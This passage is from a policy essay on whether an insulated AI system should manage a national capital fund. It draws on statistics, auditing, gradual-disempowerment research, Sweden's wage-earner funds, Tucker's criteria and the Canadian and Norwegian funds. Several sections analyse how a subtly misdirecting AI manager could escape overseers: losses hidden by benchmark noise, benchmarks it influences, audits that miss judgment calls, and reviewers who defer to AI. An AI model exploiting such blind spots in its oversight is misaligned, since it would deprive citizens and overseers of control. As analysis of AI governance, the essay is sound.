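A parliament would be more willing to act if it could prove the waste. Overseers usually judge an investment manager by comparing its returns with a benchmark, and even an excellent manager misses the benchmark by a little every year. Suppose the example fund's return normally differs from its benchmark by 2 percentage points a year, randomly and in either direction. Suppose the manager also misdirects 0.5 percent of the fund every year, perhaps because it misreads a clause in its mandate or favors companies that buy its developer's products.

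After ten years, the fund should be about 5 percentage points behind. But random differences also grow, in proportion to the square root of time, and would typically be about 6.3 points by then. A faultless manager would be at least 5 points behind about one time in five, so the shortfall would not prove to the overseers that the manager was at fault.

Statisticians commonly ask for a gap of two standard errors before they rule out luck. The standard error measures how far an average can stray by chance, and here it equals 2 points divided by the square root of the number of years. The average shortfall of 0.5 points would therefore take 64 years to reach two standard errors. By then the manager would have misdirected 19.2 trillion dollars, even if the fund had never grown. Because luck can also hide a loss, the test would have only an even chance of detecting the shortfall by that year.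 A shortfall half as large would take 256 years to reach the same threshold. Limiting the manager to differences of 1 point a year would cut the 64 years to 16, which is still longer than most politicians' careers.

This assumes a benchmark that the manager can't influence. An index of the country's large companies would mostly reflect the manager's own votes. If the manager chose directors who made every company slightly worse, the index would fall along with the fund and the gap between them would be zero. Overseers could use foreign stock markets instead, but these differ from one another for many reasons unrelated to management. If two countries' markets typically differ by 10 points a year, the same calculation gives 1,600 years. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for whole societies, which often lack outside reference points for judging how well their institutions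 serve people.

Auditors, however, don't have to wait for returns, because they can examine individual transactions. If the fund makes a million decisions a year and one in 200 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five bad decisions. Auditors who could recognize them would find in a few weeks a problem that would not show up in the returns for decades. This works well for theft, because payments to a shell company or the sale of a block of shares far below the market price look wrong to any competent accountant.

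Decisions that call for judgment are harder to audit. Suppose auditors spot half of the bad decisions but also object to one good decision in twenty. In the sample of 1,000, they would flag two or three bad decisions and about 50 good ones. The manager could plausibly explain each one, and most of its explanations would be true. Auditors also couldn't sample some losses because they leave no record, such as a factory that a company never considered building because its directors dislike risk.

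Somebody would then have to act on the auditors' findings, and studies of people working with AI give reasons to doubt that this would happen reliably. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a field evaluation of a tax department that used an AI model to find fraudulent firms. The model identified them correctly and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

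Another experiment they cite involved more than 750 management consultants. With AI help, the consultants completed 12.2 percent more tasks and the quality of their work was more than 40 percent higher, but they did worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. If they had reliably recognized and rejected bad advice, they should have done about as well on those tasks as they would have alone. The experiment used a much weaker system than today's. A better one would give bad advice less often, but reviewers would also have fewer reasons to stay alert.

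Neither finding shows how often people overrule AI advice, and a simple count would be hard to interpret. If portfolio managers accept 99 percent of the recommendations from a system like JPMorgan's Proxy IQ, the software may be excellent, or the managers may have stopped reading the recommendations. One way to tell would be to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. An overseer of the example fund could run that test on its own staff, but someone independent of the AI manager would need to write the errors.

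The reviewers would probably use AI too. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose influence over their own judgments and actions in everyday chatbot use, raises the concern that people who work with AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' output drifts away from human values. An oversight office would be slow if it insisted on unaided human judgment, and might share the manager's blind spots if it used AI.

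Even if a loss is proven, a manager is accountable only if it faces consequences. A human fund manager can lose a job, a reputation or, after a crime, their liberty. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law would first have to establish which AI acted, which is difficult when AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They propose that AI agents run a new kind of corporation with its own property, so that a fine would set back whatever goals the agents pursue. But a fine on a public capital fund would come out of citizens' dividends and go to their own government. The main penalty left would be to replace the manager, which a parliament might not dare to do.

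### People the manager would no longer need

Courts, auditors and parliaments restrain powerful institutions, and so do the many people those institutions depend on, who can refuse to cooperate. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. The leaders of large undertakings have had to persuade their workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable, but they would not have to persuade an AI workforce.

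The previous worry about a loyal AI staff concerned a president who gives improper orders. An insulated manager may receive no improper order, and the missing human staff matter because they would notice if something was going wrong. A junior analyst who thinks the fund is underfunding a useful industry can complain to a supervisor or talk to a reporter. An analyst outside the fund could still study its published votes, but wouldn't know what it considered and rejected.

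Automation would already have weakened strikes, and angry customers couldn't get away from the fund by switching companies, because it would control the competitors too. Today, an investor who thinks a company is badly run can try to buy enough shares to replace the board, but nobody could outvote a fund that held 60 percent of the shares and wouldn't sell.

*Gradual Disempowerment* builds a general theory around losses like these. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, boycotting companies or striking, and partly because they depend on people. The bargaining problem that Trammell and Ho describe involves dependence on workers, but governments and economies also depend on taxpayers, soldiers and customers. The researchers think this dependence matters more than deliberate influence, and that people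 tend to overlook it because every society has had it. If AI does the work, governments and economies depend less on people, and deliberate influence weakens too because people have less to withhold.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies and states that keep people in charge become slower and more expensive than those that don't, so they copy their rivals or fall behind. The process also spreads from one part of society to another. Economic power brings political influence, for example, and culture shapes what voters and customers want. The example fund would directly link several of these parts, because its votes would elect the boards of media companies whose reporting helps citizens decide whether to trust the fund.

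The paper distinguishes "absolute" disempowerment, in which people may struggle to meet basic needs, from "relative" disempowerment, in which they stay prosperous but lose their say. In the relative kind, elections continue and oversight boards meet, but they have little control over the AI systems that carry out policy. Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss a public capital fund, but an insulated AI manager could plausibly produce this outcome even if it worked well. Citizens would receive their dividends on time and a board would publish an annual report, but nobody outside the fund would have much influence over it.

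Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who wrote about AI-enabled coups, is unconvinced by much of the theory. He argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that its most convincing versions either need AI systems with bad goals or end with a few powerful people in control. People who own capital will still receive its income if AI systems invest it for them. He also finds it hard to see how national leaders and the heads of AI companies could lose power by accident when they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI.

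Much of this applies to the example fund, whose income would go to people by design. But Davidson's reassurance depends on owners or officials being able to instruct their AI systems. An official whose adviser warns that power is slipping away can order a change of course. Insulation is meant to take that ability away from officials, and citizens would not be able to instruct the system either. The fund's AI system could be perfectly loyal to its mandate without having to obey any living person.

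Davidson makes two further objections. The first is that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This is a serious point, since an ordinary government might misuse the fund. But it only supports accepting rule by a good manager, and it doesn't explain how anyone would find out if the manager stopped being good. The second is that gradual problems give people time to respond. For the example fund, overseers would have to notice the problem before it showed up in returns, and then be willing to act despite the drawbacks.

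Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They include plenty of feedback that makes things worse and hardly any that slows the process, as if no one would organize against losing control. He adds that people act on what they believe about a technology as well as on what it does, much as a rumor can cause a run on a sound bank. Citizens might therefore turn against an AI manager long before it did anything wrong.

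That is likely, and it is a good reason to doubt that control would slip away unnoticed. A fund that owned most of the economy would be the main subject of politics. But protesters usually win by frightening or persuading someone who can give them what they want. Ministers and commissioners would have nothing to concede if the law stopped them from changing the manager's decisions. Even protesters who only wanted one factory to stay open would have to persuade parliament to abolish the insulation, with all the drawbacks that would bring.

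### How Sweden stopped its wage-earner funds

The closest any rich democracy has come to a fund of this kind was a Swedish plan from the 1970s, and its opponents won. Its main designer was Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, the country's largest trade union confederation. LO bargained for equal pay for similar work regardless of how profitable an employer was, which left the most successful companies with large profits that their workers had in effect given up. In *Employee Investment Funds*, Meidner (1978) wrote that he wanted to support this wage policy, counteract the concentration of wealth, and give employees more influence over the economy.

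Under the plan, each company would give union-controlled funds new shares worth 20 percent of its profits every year. The money would stay in the company, but the funds would eventually own a majority of it. OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's 8 Trillion Question* reports Meidner's estimate that this would take a few decades for the economy as a whole. For Volvo, the projection was working control in five years and a majority within twenty. Red Flag's *Sweden's 'radical' Meidner plan was a defeat of the workers*, an article in a socialist newspaper hostile to the plan, gives a range of 20 to 75 years.

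A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. If a company's yearly profit equals 10 percent of its value, the funds receive new shares worth 2 percent of the company each year. At that rate, the other owners' combined stake would fall to half in 35 years. With profits of 20 percent it would take about 18 years, and with profits of 5 percent about 70. A company that reached the halfway point in year 20, as Volvo might have, would have been only about 16 percent fund-owned in year 5. On these figures, the Volvo projection treated about a sixth of the shares as enough for working control, presumably because the rest would have many separate owners. The example fund has nearly four times that share of the votes.

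LO's congress adopted the plan in 1976, after most of the 18,000 members consulted had supported it. Ikebe (2022), in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, a history of the plan based on Swedish archives, reports that right-wing opponents attacked the plan as a totalitarian menace to democracy. They feared that unions with majority stakes in most companies would control too much of national life.

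When German unions debated similar funds, Karl Pitz, a researcher at the metalworkers' union IG Metall, argued that spreading ownership would give workers only an illusion of control, because it wouldn't change who decided how companies used their assets. His argument seems to fit American pension funds, which hold enormous sums on behalf of workers while trustees, managers and consultants cast most of the votes. The sociologist Robin Blackburn called this "grey capital". An AI manager would widen the gap between ownership and control further, because citizens would own the shares while software decided how to vote them.

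Ikebe finds that leaders of the Social Democratic Party, LO's political ally, had removed the plan's radical parts before most of the business campaign against it took place. The plan's failure is usually attributed to that campaign. Employers campaigned hard, and a mass demonstration took place on 4 October 1983. The version that parliament adopted in December 1983 strictly limited how many shares the funds could acquire. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that the funds generally met their financial targets but gave workers little influence over company decisions.

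Opponents of a mature AI-run fund would have a harder time than critics of the Swedish plan did. That plan would have taken decades to reach a majority stake, and its critics could see each step coming. Businesses could pay for a campaign against the funds because the funds didn't yet own them, whereas the AI manager would already have chosen the directors who approve such spending. If Ikebe is right, elected party politicians did the most to stop the plan, and insulation would leave their successors no direct say over the fund. Sweden dissolved its funds in 1992, after seven years in which they had played so small a part in the economy that few households probably noticed the difference.

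## The case that a manager can be both insulated and accountable

People who favor insulation can reply to the Swedish example that democracies already have powerful bodies that take no orders from ministers. Most rich countries let a central bank set interest rates, which affect what families pay on their mortgages and whether employers hire. A minister who wants a rate cut before an election has no legal power to order one. Yet the governor has to explain the bank's decisions in public, usually to a committee of parliament, and parliament can change the law that governs the bank.

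Paul Tucker, who worked at the Bank of England for 30 years, proposed principles for when such an arrangement is legitimate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a commentary that reprints them, explains that under these principles independent agencies control their instruments but not their goals. In the example fund, parliament would write the mandate, and the manager would choose the investments and cast the votes. Baltensperger (2018), reviewing Tucker's book in *Tucker, Paul*, adds that such an agency remains subordinate because the legislature can reform or repeal the law governing it. The book is about agencies run by people, so applying its tests to an AI manager is an inference.

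### What insulation is for

Tucker argues for insulating officials because some policies work only if people trust a promise that politicians will later want to break, which economists call the problem of credible commitment. Suppose a government that sets interest rates itself promises 2 percent inflation. Cutting rates in the spring would produce a short boom before the November election. Workers and shopkeepers expect the cut, so in January they ask for 5 percent more, and prices rise even if the government never cuts rates. A central bank that gains nothing from the election can make the promise believable.

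The example fund has the same problem. The investors who own the other 40 percent of each company would pay less for their shares if they thought a future government might run the companies to win votes. If that fear lowered share prices by 2 percent, the fund would lose 1.2 trillion dollars even if no government ever gave a political order.

In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that expertise is necessary but can't justify independence, because expert bodies could publish advice and let politicians decide. By that reasoning, the obvious argument for an AI manager, that it would invest better than people do, supports only having an AI adviser. The adviser would publish its recommendations, and a finance minister who voted the shares differently would have to explain why. The volume of work doesn't justify insulation either. No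 minister could review a million trades a year, but a ministry can hand routine trading to software and keep the right to stop it.

### A goal that outsiders can check

Tucker would insulate an agency only after wide public debate and only if it met seven conditions, which he calls delegation criteria. One is that lawmakers can specify the agency's goal. Under his design precepts, which are rules for designing agencies, outsiders must also be able to monitor that goal, and the law should rank multiple goals so that the agency pursues a lower one only as far as the higher one allows. American laws often fall short. In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Tucker (2018) cites the Federal Communications Commission's duty to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity". Sanders's bill has a similar defect because it does not rank its five goals.

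Norway has found a way to measure its managers against a vague goal, the highest return at acceptable risk. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), parliament expresses how much risk it will accept by endorsing the share of the fund invested in company stock, now 70 percent. The ministry builds its benchmark index on that share, and anyone can compare the managers' results with the index. In 2025 their return was 0.28 percentage points below the benchmark, a shortfall that would be 168 billion dollars on the example fund.

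An AI manager could receive the same mandate, but its votes would influence the companies in its own benchmark. Parliament might instead set an absolute target that anyone could also check, such as paying out 4 percent a year and preserving the fund's value after inflation. But if AI raised the achievable return to 10 percent, a manager that earned 5 percent would meet the target every year while forgoing 3 trillion dollars, or about 8,800 dollars per citizen. Any goal stated only in returns would also reward the manager for the high prices that companies with a common owner can charge. Parliament would therefore have to rank something above returns, such as competition, and find a body that could measure it.

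An AI manager might have one advantage over people. Before appointing it, parliament could have examiners give it thousands of invented decisions, more than any candidate for a human board would sit through, and check whether it ranked the goals as the law does. Whether the example fund meets this criterion depends on its design, and on present evidence it would struggle to. Lawmakers could write a clear goal, but while the manager elected most company boards, they would have trouble telling whether it was meeting that goal.

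### Settled wishes and reliable tools

Tucker also requires that society's preferences be reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. Hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation or more financial crises, he notes, whereas voters are badly divided over environmental policy. A dependable income is probably as popular as stable prices, so the fund's basic purpose meets this condition. Opinions on how companies should behave are much less settled, and the manager would influence that behavior every time it voted in a board election. Tucker also borrows from Edmund Burke the idea that institutions earn legitimacy by lasting. No society has yet lived on dividends, so a parliament would have to write the mandate before its citizens knew from experience what they wanted.

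The example fund easily meets the requirement of a credible commitment problem, since every government would want to raise the payout before an election. Tucker warns that this can't be enough, because such problems occur throughout government, and this requirement alone would justify handing almost everything to independent agencies.

Next, people must have good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and there must be experts outside it. A fund's tools are buying, selling and voting, which investors understand well when each owns a small part of the market, but nobody has used them with 60 percent of the votes in every large company. Outside experts are easy to find today. Norway's finance ministry asked two academics at the Norwegian School of Economics, Trond Døskeland and Andre Wattø Sjuve, to examine the managers' record. They estimated that the managers' departures from the benchmark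 had added more than 400 billion kroner after costs between 1998 and 2024. Such expertise would probably fade under an AI manager, so parliament would have to pay to maintain it, perhaps by funding universities to run rival AI systems on the same data. Whether the manager meets this criterion, too, therefore depends partly on design.

### Who gains and who loses

An independent agency must not make big choices about who gets what or about society's values, and it must not materially shift the distribution of political power. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of decisions to leave with elected politicians. Setting the example fund's payout closely resembles a social security decision, because it divides money between today's citizens and later ones. Parliament could keep that decision, as Norway's politicians do under a guideline that ties spending over time to their fund's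 expected return after inflation, which the ministry estimates at 3 percent.

Shareholder votes are a harder problem. Tucker thinks central banks shouldn't try to steer credit toward particular borrowers, and that if they buy private assets, they should buy across as many sectors as possible, largely by formula. An AI manager could buy shares by formula too, but a formula that merely copied the market would not determine which directors to elect, and that choice affects prices, jobs and news coverage.

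As long as one manager casts all the votes, the fund fails this criterion by a wide margin, even though central banks also move money from some people to others. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates costs a family with a 300,000-dollar floating-rate mortgage 3,000 dollars a year, while a one-point cut in the example fund's payout costs a household of four about 7,060 dollars. Since Tucker objects only to big choices, a defender could argue from these figures that the fund goes only a little further than a central bank. But a government that dislikes what high interest rates do to borrowers can tax other people and compensate them. In the example, the government would have little to tax apart from companies whose boards the manager elects. The manager would also decide who runs the newspapers, which a central bank does not.

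Because of that failure, the example fund's votes would go to the officeholders whom insulation was meant to keep out, since Tucker considers political control sensible for any job that can't satisfy his principles. His scheme assumes that ordinary politics can tolerably handle whatever independent agencies shouldn't. That seems right for tax policy but may be wrong for a fund that pays everyone's income. If it is wrong, the problem is how much power the fund holds, whoever manages it.

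### Officials who want respect

Parliament must also be able to oversee the agency. Tucker wants legislators to judge both how well the agency does its job and whether the job itself makes sense. An AI manager might make its performance easier to judge, because it could record every decision and answer written questions from every member in an afternoon. But legislators have to work out for themselves whether the arrangement makes sense, and an AI manager can't decide for them whether the law should change. The fund could meet this requirement if parliament paid for a large expert staff of its own.

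Tucker's remaining criterion is the oddest to apply to a machine. Society must be able to give an agency's policymakers enough esteem to bind them to its goal. The idea rests partly on work by the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini on what officials want. Politicians want to be popular at the next election, so they benefit from pleasing people now. Technocrats want a professional and public reputation for doing the job that the law gave them. A central banker who lets inflation rise to help a president will face criticism from colleagues for years. Tucker connects this with an old republican idea of honor, and quotes Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, who thought governors needed "the ability to be unpopular when circumstances require".

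Nobody knows whether an AI system can care about its reputation in this way. A developer could train one to write as if it did, but it has no career or retirement that a bad reputation could harm. The fund does not meet Tucker's condition as he words it.

A defender's best reply is that esteem protects against temptations an AI manager might not have. It doesn't hope for a job at an investment bank or an invitation from the president, and if training gave it the mandate as its only aim, it would need no such protection. The public would then have to rely on the developer's assurance that the training had worked. With a human official, people can judge roughly how much disgrace would hurt, so they have a reason for trust that doesn't depend on knowing what the official is thinking.

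Parliament could instead rely on the reputations of people around the system. A public failure at the fund would alarm the developer's other customers, which would give the developer a reason to build the manager carefully, but also a reason to hide its mistakes. Human trustees could sign the manager's yearly accounts and so stake their reputations on them. That would work only if they could see what the manager was doing and stop it, because otherwise they would take the blame for decisions they never made. Parliament could also reopen the job to rival systems every few years and publish how each would have handled the same decisions. A manager with a poor record could then lose the job even if it did not care what people thought of it, provided that switching was feasible. Under any of these arrangements, people would still have to watch the manager closely, because they could not count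 on its sense of honor when they looked away.

### If parliament insulates the manager anyway

Few agencies satisfy every criterion. Money and Banking finds gaps between the criteria and the Federal Reserve's current practice but still considers the case for the Fed's independence compelling. A parliament might decide to insulate an AI manager that fails some of the criteria. The design precepts would then limit the damage by requiring a statement of the agency's purpose and powers, fixed procedures, published principles for using discretion, enough openness for elected representatives to judge the agency, and a plan for emergencies.

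An AI manager could satisfy some of Tucker's precepts better than a committee can. For example, it could publish its full instructions, although traders might exploit them. The precepts also allow politicians to override the manager, as long as the law spells out that power and anyone who uses it tells the legislature and the public. So Tucker's kind of insulation doesn't require engineers to build a system that no one can override.

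Other precepts assume that several people make the decisions. A committee of equals should vote after discussion, and its members should serve long, staggered terms under an appointment process that stops any one politician from filling it with allies. Open disagreement then informs the public, and members can stop one another from pursuing private goals. Tucker complains in The Regulatory Review that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices how lenders treat customers, gives too much power to a single policymaker. A thousand copies of one AI model would be closer to a single policymaker than to a committee. Models from several developers could vote and publish their dissents, although models trained on much the same data might share blind spots.

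### Canada's fund and the provinces

CPP Investments, which manages the money behind Canada's national pension plan, meets several of the precepts. It invests for more than 22 million people and held 793.3 billion Canadian dollars at the end of March 2026. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act* (1997), it has twelve directors. The finance minister consults the provinces and recommends directors to the federal cabinet, which appoints them and can remove them only for cause. Their terms last up to three years, and as far as possible no more than half end in any one year. Government employees and members of parliament can't serve. Neither can anyone "who is not a natural person", which would exclude Kazakhstan's SKAI.

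The directors approve the investment policies, hire the chief executive and set managers' pay. They may delegate a good deal to the fund's officers, but not the power to set investment policy. Under this law, an AI system could therefore do much of the trading, but people would still have to write the policy it followed.

The Hoover Institution notes that the fund's assets are legally separate from the government's general finances. The board isn't an agent of the state and may do nothing inconsistent with its purpose of helping the pension plan pay its members by earning the highest return without undue risk of loss. The board publishes quarterly statements and an annual report, which the minister lays before both houses of parliament, and every two years it holds a public meeting in each participating province. The minister can order a special audit at the fund's expense and must have the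 board's systems examined at least every six years. Anyone who signs a false report in the course of these duties risks a fine of up to 100,000 dollars, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

According to CPP Investments, changing the governing law requires the agreement of the federal government and two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. A witness confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the rule also covers regulations (openparliament.ca). Ontario has more than a third of the population, so it can block a change alone. A prime minister who wanted to spend the fund before an election would need the consent of provincial leaders, some of whom would oppose the prime minister's re-election.

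Making a law hard to change protects a bad law as well as a good one. Canadians can accept that partly because the directors' terms run out every few years even if the law never changes. An AI manager wouldn't retire, so making its law hard to change could easily make the manager hard to remove, unless the law gave it a fixed term.

### Norway's fund and its parliament

Norwegian politicians make the most important decisions about the country's sovereign wealth fund. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance estimates that about 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money the state paid in and the return on the benchmark index that the ministry set. Norges Bank, the central bank, chooses individual investments and votes the fund's shares without taking instructions from the ministry. Politicians can probably leave the managers alone partly because the managers' choices account for so little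 of its value.

The managers also have to appear before parliament. In May 2026 Tangen told the finance committee that the fund had trailed its benchmark for a third year running, mainly because of its real estate. He said he wasn't satisfied and described a new property strategy. Ida Wolden Bache, the central bank's governor, said at the same hearing that the bank took the criticism of how it handled the fund's investments during the war in Gaza seriously.

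These hearings matter even though the committee can't fire anyone. When the bank hired Tangen in 2020, the government had no power to appoint or reject him. But as News in English reported, Julie Brodtkorb, who led the bank's supervisory council, told the committee that the council did not share the bank's view that the risk of conflicts of interest was gone. An AI manager would have no private fortune to question, but its developer would have investors and other customers, and a committee would need the power to question the developer's executives about them.

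The clearest recent evidence of how insulated managers respond to elected politicians comes from the fund's ethical rules. Until late 2025, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies to exclude, and Norges Bank decided whether to sell. According to Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025), links with Israel's war in Gaza could have forced the fund to sell its shares in several large American technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. That would have been drastic, because the fund's ten largest holdings, seven of them American technology companies, made up 21.3 percent of its share portfolio at the end of 2025.

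On 4 November 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 to have the rules rewritten (Bloomberg, *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments*, 2025). The Labour government needed conservative votes to win because its usual allies were opposed. Three days later the government appointed a commission to review the rules. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) set out the interim arrangements. The council would keep monitoring companies but stop recommending exclusions. The bank would stop deciding on exclusions, though it could still talk to companies, vote and sell shares for ordinary reasons. Cecilie Hellestveit, a specialist in international law, resigned from the council after eleven years, according to *Hvorfor bytte ut et vinnerlag?* (Yttredal, 2026), a newspaper interview with her.

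The commission reported on 15 October 2026. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), it proposed that the council assess ethical risks but leave the bank to choose the remedy, and that the bank generally try to influence a company before selling its shares. Under the proposal, the fund could also buy shares in nuclear weapons makers based in certain allied countries. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the commission would let economic considerations override ethical ones, although parliament had earlier affirmed unanimously that the fund's two ethical objectives, earning returns and staying out of companies involved in serious abuses, were equally important. Even a parliament that agrees on a mandate may not have decided how to rank the goals.

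Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warns that the changes to the Norwegian fund's ethical framework could weaken independent scrutiny and transparency, though the commission wants the bank to keep publishing its reasons for exclusions. News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports furious reactions from the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes Labour needs to pass its budget, and approval from the right-wing Progress Party. The government will consult the public before it proposes anything.

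Supporters of insulation can fairly count this as a success, because politicians openly took back a choice about values, while the managers accepted this and kept choosing investments without instructions. But the politicians suspended an ethical limit within weeks once it threatened to become expensive. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* objects that this implies a large enough company can escape divestment whatever it does. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether Norway can still afford its principles now that its welfare state depends on the fund's returns. Transfers from the fund pay for about 27 percent of the 2026 state budget. If dividends replaced wages, voters would have much more to lose from principles that reduced returns.

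### What depends on people and on a small stake

Some of these arrangements would work whoever managed the money. Parliament could still keep the fund's assets separate, hold hearings, order audits and rewrite the mandate. Others, such as Canada's prison terms for false reports, depend on managers being people. CPP Investments' *About the Board* explains that directors use market benchmarks to help set managers' bonuses, which would not motivate software. Hellestveit's resignation alerted Norwegians that someone who knew the system well objected to what was happening to it. An AI manager that disagreed with its instructions would have no obvious way to show its objection through a comparable sacrifice.

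Benchmarks and divestment also depend on the fund owning a small part of the market. Norway has a second, smaller fund that invests largely at home. European Pensions' *GPFN plays 'cornerstone' role in Norwegian equity market* reports that it holds more than 5 percent of the Oslo stock market and is the largest shareholder in 11 listed companies. The ministry still measures it against an index, which it beat by 0.76 percentage points in 2025. Because other owners outvote it in most companies, its mistakes show up as a gap between its results and the market's, but the example fund's mistakes might not. This comparison would probably become less useful well before a fund reached 60 percent, since the projection for Volvo assumed that a much smaller stake could give working control.

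### Powers that grow in a crisis

Tucker himself worries about the powers that independent agencies gain after politicians have set their limits. During and after the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought assets on a huge scale, steered credit to parts of the economy and gained new powers to regulate banks. Tucker says they became a "new third pillar" of unelected power, beside judges and the military. He describes how one function leads to another. A central bank lends to sound banks during a panic, so it needs to know which banks are sound. It then wants to influence the safety margin banks must keep, and to be sure that somebody supervises them competently. Each step is reasonable, and together they can expand a central bank's power even if nobody there seeks it.

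The same could happen to an AI manager. Suppose share prices halve and several banks are about to fail. The fund has more money than anyone else, so ministers ask the manager to rescue the banks. To do that, it needs their confidential accounts and the right to set conditions. After the arrangement has worked once, few ministers want to be responsible for the next rescue. Tucker notes that politicians know technocrats will act if politicians don't.

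His precepts would require an agency to consult elected leaders before using its legal powers in ways nobody had contemplated. Only the legislature, or ministers it had delegated the task to, could extend those powers. Baltensperger points to the tension between predictable policy and the flexibility needed in a crisis. That tension would be greatest over a weekend when banks had to reopen on Monday and an AI manager could draft a rescue in minutes.

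Insulation can also outlast the reason for it. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that the commitment argument for independent central banks lost its force once the main problem was too little inflation. Tucker replied that elected politicians would also have found it hard to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because it hurt voters with savings. If a parliament insulated an AI manager indefinitely, nobody would have a duty to revisit such questions.

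Courts cannot fill the gap either. A judge could strike down a vote that the manager cast to reward a political party, or decide who may dismiss an official, the question in *Slaughter* and *Cook*. But thousands of slates of directors might satisfy a mandate to seek the highest return at acceptable risk. A judge who reviewed one of them could only defer to the manager or impose another choice, and voters would not have chosen the manager or, in most cases, the judge.

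Tucker writes in The Regulatory Review that if independent agencies suffer from a democratic deficit, "the judiciary cannot cure it". People put up with bad governments partly because they can vote them out, but they can't vote out unelected officials. He wants technocrats to retreat somewhat and elected legislators to set clearer goals. Wallach, in *Book review*, agrees that there are grounds for optimism if legislators and officials understand their roles, but calls that "a big if". Legislators whose voters live on the fund's dividends would have more reason than usual to leave the hard choices to the manager.

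## The case against holding the capital in one fund

If applying Tucker's criteria would only return the example fund's votes to elected politicians, we may need to ask whether one fund should hold this much capital before asking who should manage it. Anyone who casts 60 percent of the votes in every large company has too much power, and replacing politicians with an AI system only changes who has it. If this is right, the remedy is to divide the capital among more owners.

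### What citizens would control

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing income after AGI by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. Philanthropy ranks lowest because the rich could stop giving. Universal basic income comes next, followed by a state fund. Universal basic capital ranks higher because citizens vote their own shares and collect their own dividends. Under the top-ranked option, each citizen also owns valuable equipment with a switch to direct it, shut it down or even destroy it.

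Universal basic capital has older roots. *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth*, published in Noema, a magazine that promotes the idea, cites the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted a "property-owning democracy" with widely spread productive assets. Rawls took the phrase from the economist James Meade. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used to favor cash payments but now favors an ownership share for everyone, according to Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*.

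A government could also hand out cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. Trammell and Ho give two reasons, besides the advantages of scale, why it might choose not to. Many people would save too little. Concentrated capital could also give the wealthiest undue influence over everyone else, so a person who owns shares protects other people too, much as the American founders argued about guns. Spending the cash is a reasonable private choice, but if most people do it, capital stays concentrated.

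### Ten funds instead of one

Suppose parliament splits the example fund into ten and each citizen chooses one. Each fund would have about 34 million members, 6 trillion dollars and 6 percent of the votes in every large company. It would still be about three times the size of Norway's fund, so it should lose few of the advantages of scale. Nine of the ten managers would have to agree to outvote all the other shareholders, although six would be enough if the private owners split evenly. A president would have to pressure several managers instead of one. That would be harder if different people appointed them, but not much harder if a single ministry licensed them all.

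Citizens could also switch funds. Each would have about $176,000 in a fund, and because all ten funds would hold the same companies, a fund could transfer a departing member's shares to a rival without selling anything. If a million members left over a vote they disliked, their old fund would lose about 3 percent of its assets. The law would have to exempt these transfers from tax.

Parliament would also find it easier to dismiss a manager if ten funds held the capital. If one fund stopped paying for three months during a handover, its members would miss about 60 billion dollars, which the other nine funds could lend them from 0.1 percent of their assets. But competition would not reveal a bad manager any sooner. Under the same assumptions as before, a manager that wasted 0.5 percent a year would take about 71 years to fall clearly behind the average of its nine rivals, and 64 years to fall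 clearly behind a fixed benchmark, because the rivals' returns also depend on luck.

Splitting the capital would not end the problem of a common owner either. In the example of the two airlines' price war, each of the ten funds would own 6 percent of each airline and lose 3 million dollars. Parliament could instead give each fund 60 percent of a tenth of the companies and put the two airlines in different funds, which would give the airlines a reason to compete. But each manager would then have complete control of its own companies, and members would depend on how a few industries perform. A fund also could no longer hand over a departing member's shares without weakening its control or giving two rival funds a stake in the same company.

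### Ten funds and one AI model

All this assumes that the ten managers make different decisions. If they used the same AI model with the same instructions, they would usually vote together, recreating the 60 percent block. Citizens could still change funds, but the new manager would usually vote their shares the same way.

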